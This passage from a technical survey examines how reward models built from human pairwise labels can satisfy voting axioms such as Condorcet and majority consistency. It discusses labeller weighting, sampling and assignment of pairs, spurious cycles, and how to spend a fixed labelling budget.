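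The experiments do not test the case where the method's Pareto proof fails, in which labellers skip pairs and different people compare different pairs of the same responses. Within each election, all five people ranked all four statements. The only missing comparisons are between statements from different elections, and the programme imposes no constraints on those. "Unanimous" therefore means that the five people in one election agreed, which is the observed version of Pareto optimality for the combined data. The synthetic experiments also use complete rankings.

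### Voters who answer different numbers of pairs

A rule can also fail by giving some voters too much influence. Terzopoulou and Endriss compare two weighting schemes, equal weight per comparison and equal weight per voter, which can differ greatly in how much influence they give each voter. In their example of peer grading, one grader ranks three of twenty submissions and another ranks all twenty. With equal weight per voter, each of the first grader's 3 comparisons counts about 63 times as much as each of the second's 190.

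*Restricted majoritarianism* is the axiom that selects equal weight per comparison. It requires the majority to win on any pair that no voter compares with anything else, since such a majority cannot contribute to a cycle. Suppose five voters have stated only a ≻ b, while six have stated b ≻ a and nine other preferences each, none of them involving a or b. With equal weight per voter, a gets 5 points and b gets 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the minority wins. The proof generalises this example by splitting n voters as evenly as possible. Any difference in weight then lets the smaller group win once n is large enough, so all weights must be equal.

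Under the *splitting* axiom, pooling compatible ballots must not change the result. When each voter starts with a single comparison, this axiom selects equal weight per voter. Two such voters each give their comparison a weight of 1. After pooling, both ballots contain both comparisons with a weight of ½ each, so each comparison's total weight is still 1.

No weighting scheme works for ballots of every size. For example, equal weight per voter fails when a voter with one comparison pools with a voter who has two, because the weight of the single comparison drops from 1 to ⅔ and the weight of each of the other two rises from ½ to ⅔. This scheme still works when all the pooled ballots are the same size.

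Giving each comparison equal weight is the right choice for someone who needs the axioms based on observed majorities. The resulting ranking agrees with as many labels as possible, so it follows every majority outside a cycle and puts any Condorcet winner first. Giving each voter equal weight guarantees neither property, as the example with eleven labellers shows, but it stops a few prolific labellers from deciding the whole ranking. Neither scheme guarantees Pareto optimality. In the sixteen-voter example, each voter has stated one comparison, so both schemes return the same ranking of b, c, d, a.

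If every labeller answers the same number of pairs, the choice of scheme doesn't matter. On complete rankings, all these schemes reduce to the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with voters' pairwise preferences. Finding that ranking is computationally hard in general, but nine responses have only 362,880 possible rankings, so a computer can check them all.

### Choosing a repair

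The last column of the table uses observed majorities, strict first choices and the observed version of Pareto optimality without the requirements inside loops. The entries for fitted scores assume a weak squared penalty.

| Repair | Data it needs | Secured on complete rankings | Secured on incomplete profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| majority-vote labels with free scores (Xiao and colleagues) | several labels per pair | all four axioms | all except Pareto optimality |
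| Copeland rule with Pareto constraints (Ge and colleagues) | features, majority directions, unanimous pairs | Pareto optimality and majority consistency; pairwise majority consistency if the ranking is feasible; all assume feasible ballots | Pareto optimality and feasible pairwise majority consistency, if one linear score respects every unanimous pair |
| balanced comparisons (Hollender and Kraiczy) | uniform directions, equal lengths, linear voters | Pareto optimality | Pareto optimality in the large-sample limit, if assignment is random |
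| linear scores with slack (Nasipuri and colleagues) | features, majority directions, unanimous pairs | all four, but only with the slack included | all except Pareto optimality, with the slack included |
| the same, keeping unanimous pairs first | the same, plus the size of each majority | all four, with the slack included | all four, with the slack included |
| equal weight per comparison (Terzopoulou and Endriss) | label counts for each pair | all four | all except Pareto optimality |
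| equal weight per voter (Terzopoulou and Endriss) | labeller identifiers | all four | none of the four |

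## Collect comparisons that reveal the population's majorities

A reward model can satisfy every axiom on a dataset and still rank first a response that most people would vote against. The tests compare the model's ranking with the recorded labels, and the majorities in those labels may differ from the majorities in the population the developer cares about, such as everyone who will use the model. Whether they match depends on who the labellers are, how many compare each pair and which pairs they see.

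### What one label per pair reveals

Treat the colour profile as a large population in which 60 per cent of people rank blue ≻ red ≻ green and 40 per cent rank red ≻ green ≻ blue. Blue is the population's Condorcet winner, with 60 per cent of the vote against each rival. Now suppose a developer picks one random labeller for each pair. The label on blue and red favours blue with probability 0.6, and so does the label on blue and green. The label on red and green always favours red. This leaves three outcomes:

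- blue wins both its contests, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- red beats blue, and so wins both of its own contests, with probability 0.40
- blue beats red but loses to green, which makes a cycle, with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

With one label per pair, the reward model satisfies Condorcet consistency every time, yet it puts red first more often than blue.

If one randomly chosen labeller ranks all three colours instead, blue comes first with probability 0.60 and no cycle can occur, but that one person decides the result.

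More labels help, though slowly. Let q be the probability that blue wins a contest with n labels, where n is odd:

$$q = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{\,n-k}.$$

If different people label each pair, blue wins both contests with probability q², red does so with probability 1 − q, and a cycle appears with probability q(1 − q). If the same n people rank all three colours, blue wins both contests with probability q.

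| Labels per pair | Blue wins both | Red wins both | Cycle | Blue wins both if n people rank all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 101 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Rankings do better here because everyone who prefers blue to red also prefers blue to green, so blue wins both contests or neither. They do worse when the Condorcet winner is a compromise. Suppose a third of the population ranks green ≻ blue ≻ red, a third red ≻ blue ≻ green and a third blue ≻ red ≻ green. Blue again beats both rivals, this time by two to one. One label per pair shows blue beating both with probability 0.44, but one person's ranking does so with probability 0.33, because two thirds of people put another colour first. The probabilities rise to 0.62 with five labels per pair and 0.58 with five full rankings.

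Close majorities take many labels to detect. For a 95 per cent chance that the labels on a single pair favour the majority's side, a developer needs about 67 labels if 60 per cent of the population is on that side, about 270 if 55 per cent is, and about 6,800 if 51 per cent is. A longer list of responses requires more labels. If a Condorcet winner among nine responses has 60 per cent support in each of its eight contests, five separate labels per pair show all eight wins only 5 per cent of the time. Twenty-five labels per pair do so 26 per cent of the time, and 101 do so 84 per cent of the time.

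Pooling single labels from many prompts doesn't solve this for an ordinary reward model. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a blue, a red and a green kind of response, and the model gives each kind a single score that it uses on every prompt. Each prompt has one label per pair, but the model in effect fits the pooled totals of about 600–400, 600–400 and 1,000–0. It then follows the Borda rule and puts red first. The theorem about single labels doesn't apply here because it assumes separate scores for each prompt.

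### Who labels which pair

The calculations above assume that every label comes from a random member of the population. A majority can flip if only one group compares a pair, as in the earlier example with groups of 60 and 40 labellers. Uneven assignment can also create a cycle. Suppose the labellers who put blue first work the day shift and those who put red first work the evening shift. If the day shift labels blue against red and the evening shift labels blue against green, the data show blue over red, red over green and green over blue. Checking agreement between labellers would not reveal the problem, because everyone who compared a given pair agrees.

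The simplest safeguard is to assign pairs to labellers at random. If the developer knows which group each label came from, reweighting can also help. For example, if 20 day-shift labellers all prefer blue to red and 80 evening-shift labellers all prefer red, blue loses 20–80. Weighting the groups by their shares of the population, 60 and 40 per cent, restores blue's 60 per cent majority. Reweighting needs some labels from both groups on every pair, and it can't correct for differences the developer hasn't recorded.

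Random assignment makes the labels represent the pool of labellers, which may differ from the population. If only 40 per cent of the pool puts blue first, red will beat blue in a sample of 101 labels with probability 0.98. Collecting more labels from the same pool reduces only the sampling error within that pool. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model must generalise from sampled annotators to a broader population of users, as well as to new prompts and responses.

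The choice of pairs to compare can matter as much as the choice of people. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers a population whose majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. If nobody compares a with c, the fitted model ranks a first. Leaving out a against b puts b first, and leaving out b against c puts c first. In each case the two remaining majorities are consistent with each other, so the choice of pairs determines the winner and the data don't reveal the cycle.

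### How developers gather comparisons

OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine responses for InstructGPT, a language model it released in 2022. Later work uses more varied sources. In one experiment, Pásztor and colleagues estimated preferences from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people annotated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In a larger experiment, they used a 70-billion-parameter language model to judge pairs of responses. When a model supplies the labels, querying it repeatedly can reduce noise in them but adds no human voters.

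*SP-Rank* (2026) is a dataset in which each voter gave preferences over a small subset of the alternatives, either four of 50 or five of 36. A full ranking of four covers 6 of the 1,225 pairs among 50 alternatives (0.5 per cent), and a full ranking of five covers 10 of the 630 pairs among 36 (1.6 per cent). The paper suggests that larger subsets bring the combined result closer to the correct ranking. However, the voters with larger subsets also had the shorter list of alternatives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subset size.

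The number of labels per pair also varies, from one in the analysis by Xiao and colleagues to five in the Habermas Machine data. Five is closer to what an audit needs, but the table above shows how often five people can miss a 60 per cent majority.

Many descriptions of preference data leave out the labeller. The standard record in the survey by Halpern and colleagues contains only the prompt, the preferred response and the other response. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) adds an identifier for the labeller. PRISM must also link ratings to people, since Ghafouri and colleagues could compare repeated ratings by the same person. A random code for each labeller is enough, so a developer doesn't need to store names.

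Without such a code, an auditor cannot test majority consistency or add comparisons that follow by transitivity. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives another reason to keep the code, which is that anonymous preferences cannot reveal the population's average reward. It reports that even a little information about annotators improves the result considerably, and that full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the best single policy for that average.

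### Cycles that come from the sample

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) examines how often majorities form a cycle when a panel of labellers ranks many responses. It shows that, if there are no ties, any cycle implies a cycle of three, so an auditor with nine responses needs to check only 84 triples. This shortcut fails if some pairs lack a majority. For example, a cycle of four responses contains no cycle of three if nobody has compared the responses that aren't next to each other in the cycle.

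In their model, each response has a positive weight, and each labeller builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. If there are at least three labellers and the weights stay within fixed limits, then for n responses

$$P(\text{cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where the constants c₁ and c₂ don't depend on n. With a fixed panel, the probability of a cycle therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the list of responses grows.

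The probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls more slowly. With m labellers and n responses, it falls roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three labellers it falls as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. With five labellers it falls as n^(−2/3), and with very large panels the rate approaches 1/n.

In Liu and colleagues' model, a random person prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is a Bradley–Terry model with scores log λ, so if the weights differ, the population's majorities contain no cycle and a reward model can represent them perfectly. Cycles appear because a small panel judges a growing number of nearly even contests. For a fixed list of responses, a larger random panel would eventually remove the cycles. The model therefore supports a narrower claim than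 Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

Real populations can still have cycles of their own. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6 per cent of the mixtures were cyclic. This figure assumes that all mixtures are equally likely, and there is no reason to expect that of real opinion. Still, it suggests caution about treating a cycle in sparse data as a fact about the population, because single labels produced a cycle 24 per cent of the time in a colour population that has none.

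Asking people for rankings also removes some accidental cycles. Suppose people are evenly split on three responses. If a different three people label each pair, each majority is a coin toss and a cycle appears 25 per cent of the time. If three people with random rankings each rank all three responses, which also produces nine labels, a cycle appears only about 6 per cent of the time.

### What single comparisons cannot identify

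With enough random labels, single comparisons reveal the population's vote share on every pair. An auditor needs only these shares to check pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. The shares do not show which preferences the same person tends to hold.

The proof by Chidambaram and colleagues uses a population in which half the people assign certain weights to the features of a response and the other half assign the opposite weights. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Suppose the three responses are casual, neutral and formal, scoring −1, 0 and 1 for formality. Half of one population gives formality a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2, while everyone in a second population gives it a weight of 0. If each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, no number of single pairwise labels can distinguish the two populations.

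Asking each person to choose the best of the three responses distinguishes the divided population from the indifferent one. The neutral response gets about 12 per cent of the choices in the divided population and 33 per cent in the indifferent one. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics that generalises this result. Under a linear model, a single choice per person from at least three options can identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features vary enough, that the options are assigned independently of people's preferences, and that the distribution does not have extremely heavy tails. It also assumes an unlimited number of people.

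Asking each person for a second comparison can also separate the two populations. Suppose each person compares formal with neutral and then neutral with casual. Both answers favour the same direction, more formal or less formal, 79 per cent of the time in the divided population and 50 per cent in the indifferent one. This works only if the developer records which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of voter types under mild structural conditions. Learning one person's weights from pairwise answers alone takes many more comparisons, because the number of sufficiently different comparisons needed grows with the number of features.

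Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user gave one answer, and the method sorted users into types while training a language model for each type. Having users choose among three responses instead of two raised accuracy from 51.5 to 58.4 per cent for one of the opposed types and from 55.0 to 58.4 per cent for the other. For the third type, accuracy fell from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent. Models trained on large datasets with known user types reached between 71 and 77 per cent. The gain is modest, and part of it may come from the extra information in each answer, since choosing one of three responses gives two pairwise comparisons.

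Similar results hold for other models and goals. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot identify correlations between people's preferences for different responses, but best-of-three choices can. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, classify measures of disagreement by the smallest set of options a survey must ask about. Several existing measures, including the variance in a candidate's rank, require sets of three. By the same reasoning, majority consistency requires the full set, because it depends on who comes first among all the candidates.

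Even then, an equal split may not reflect a lasting division of opinion. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates persistent differences between people from answers in which a forced choice pushed people to one side. Offering a tie button and repeating a few questions helps distinguish the two.

### Choosing the next question

A developer who sees earlier answers before choosing the next question may need fewer labels. The simplest way to do this is sorting. If the labeller's preferences are transitive, a good sorting procedure can rank nine responses with at most 19 pairwise questions instead of all 36. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) notes that the number of questions needed to fully rank m candidates grows in proportion to m log m.

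Often the auditor doesn't need a full ranking. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) studies a planner who wants to know only which type of preference a person has, and who asks the person to pick a favourite from each of several menus. For majority consistency, the type is the person's first choice, which one menu containing every response reveals. The same question can also save work on Condorcet consistency, because if someone picks *a* from all nine responses, the auditor learns that this person prefers *a* to each of the other eight.

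Shah and Yu test a method that asks every voter for a favourite, then a second favourite, and so on. After each round, it stops asking voters who have already placed every candidate that could still win. They tested each rule on at least 7,000 real election profiles, and the median number of questions was typically about twice the minimum that could have revealed the winner in hindsight. This was also true of the Copeland rule, and the ratio did not clearly rise with the number of candidates.

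Their worst case for Condorcet consistency is much less encouraging, but it depends on asking voters for their rankings from the top down. Almost half the voters rank w first and c second. Most of the others put both near the bottom, with c above w, except for two voters who put w above c. Those two votes make w the Condorcet winner, and the method may have to go through almost every remaining ballot to find them. If voters could be asked "w or c?" directly, one question would settle that comparison on each of those ballots.

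However the questions are chosen, a minimum number is needed to establish that a candidate, a, is a necessary Condorcet winner. More than half of all voters must be known to prefer a to each rival. With pairwise questions, a voter needs at least one question for every rival placed below a, since each of those rivals must lose a comparison. For 25 voters and nine responses, that makes at least 13 × 8 = 104 questions. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proves a similar lower bound of nm/2, with n voters and m candidates, for a different notion of an acceptable outcome. That would be about 113 here.

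### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford 15 labels for the three colours.

| Use of 15 labels | Chance that the data show blue winning both contests |
|---|---|
| all 15 on blue against red | 0 |
| five on each pair, from different people | 0.47 |
| one on red against green, seven on each of the other pairs | 0.50 |
| five people rank all three colours | 0.68 |

The first design identifies the blue–red majority correctly 79 per cent of the time but gives no information about green. If the axiom requires a contest that has no labels, the developer should therefore cover more pairs first. If the list of responses is too long to cover, the developer should shorten it, starting with near-copies. Halpern and colleagues note that comparing small variations of one answer adds little information.

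Longer rankings are usually the best next step, provided several people rank the same responses. They cover every pair, reveal first choices and rule out cycles in any one person's preferences. Separate labels can do slightly better when the population's Condorcet winner is a compromise that few people rank first. Long rankings also help only if people can make them carefully, since a labeller who loses patience partway through will add noise or ties that look like preferences.

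Once every necessary pair has some labels, additional labels should go to close contests. Suppose a developer has 200 labels and nine responses, one of which has 60 per cent support against each of the others. Five labels on each of the 36 pairs would use 180 labels and confirm that this response wins all eight of its contests about 5 per cent of the time. Putting 25 labels on each of those eight contests would use all 200 and confirm it 26 per cent of the time. The developer must choose which response to test before collecting those labels, because a response that leads in an early round may be ahead partly by luck.

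Finer answer scales may not get more from each label. *When Less Is More* (2025) reports simulations that ranked items by counting their wins. Reducing graded answers to a choice between two options recovered the true ranking more accurately, especially when the answers were noisy.

A sensible default for a developer who wants to check the axioms is to keep the large training set of single labels and add a smaller audit set. On each audit prompt, 25 randomly chosen people rank the same four responses, and each ranking is stored with a code for the person who gave it. This takes at most 125 pairwise questions per prompt if the interface sorts the responses as answers come in, and it yields 25 votes on every pair. If the population were evenly split on a pair, a given response would lead by 18–7 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The developer should treat closer results as undetermined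 for the population, even though the dataset has a majority, and spend any remaining budget on new labellers for those pairs.
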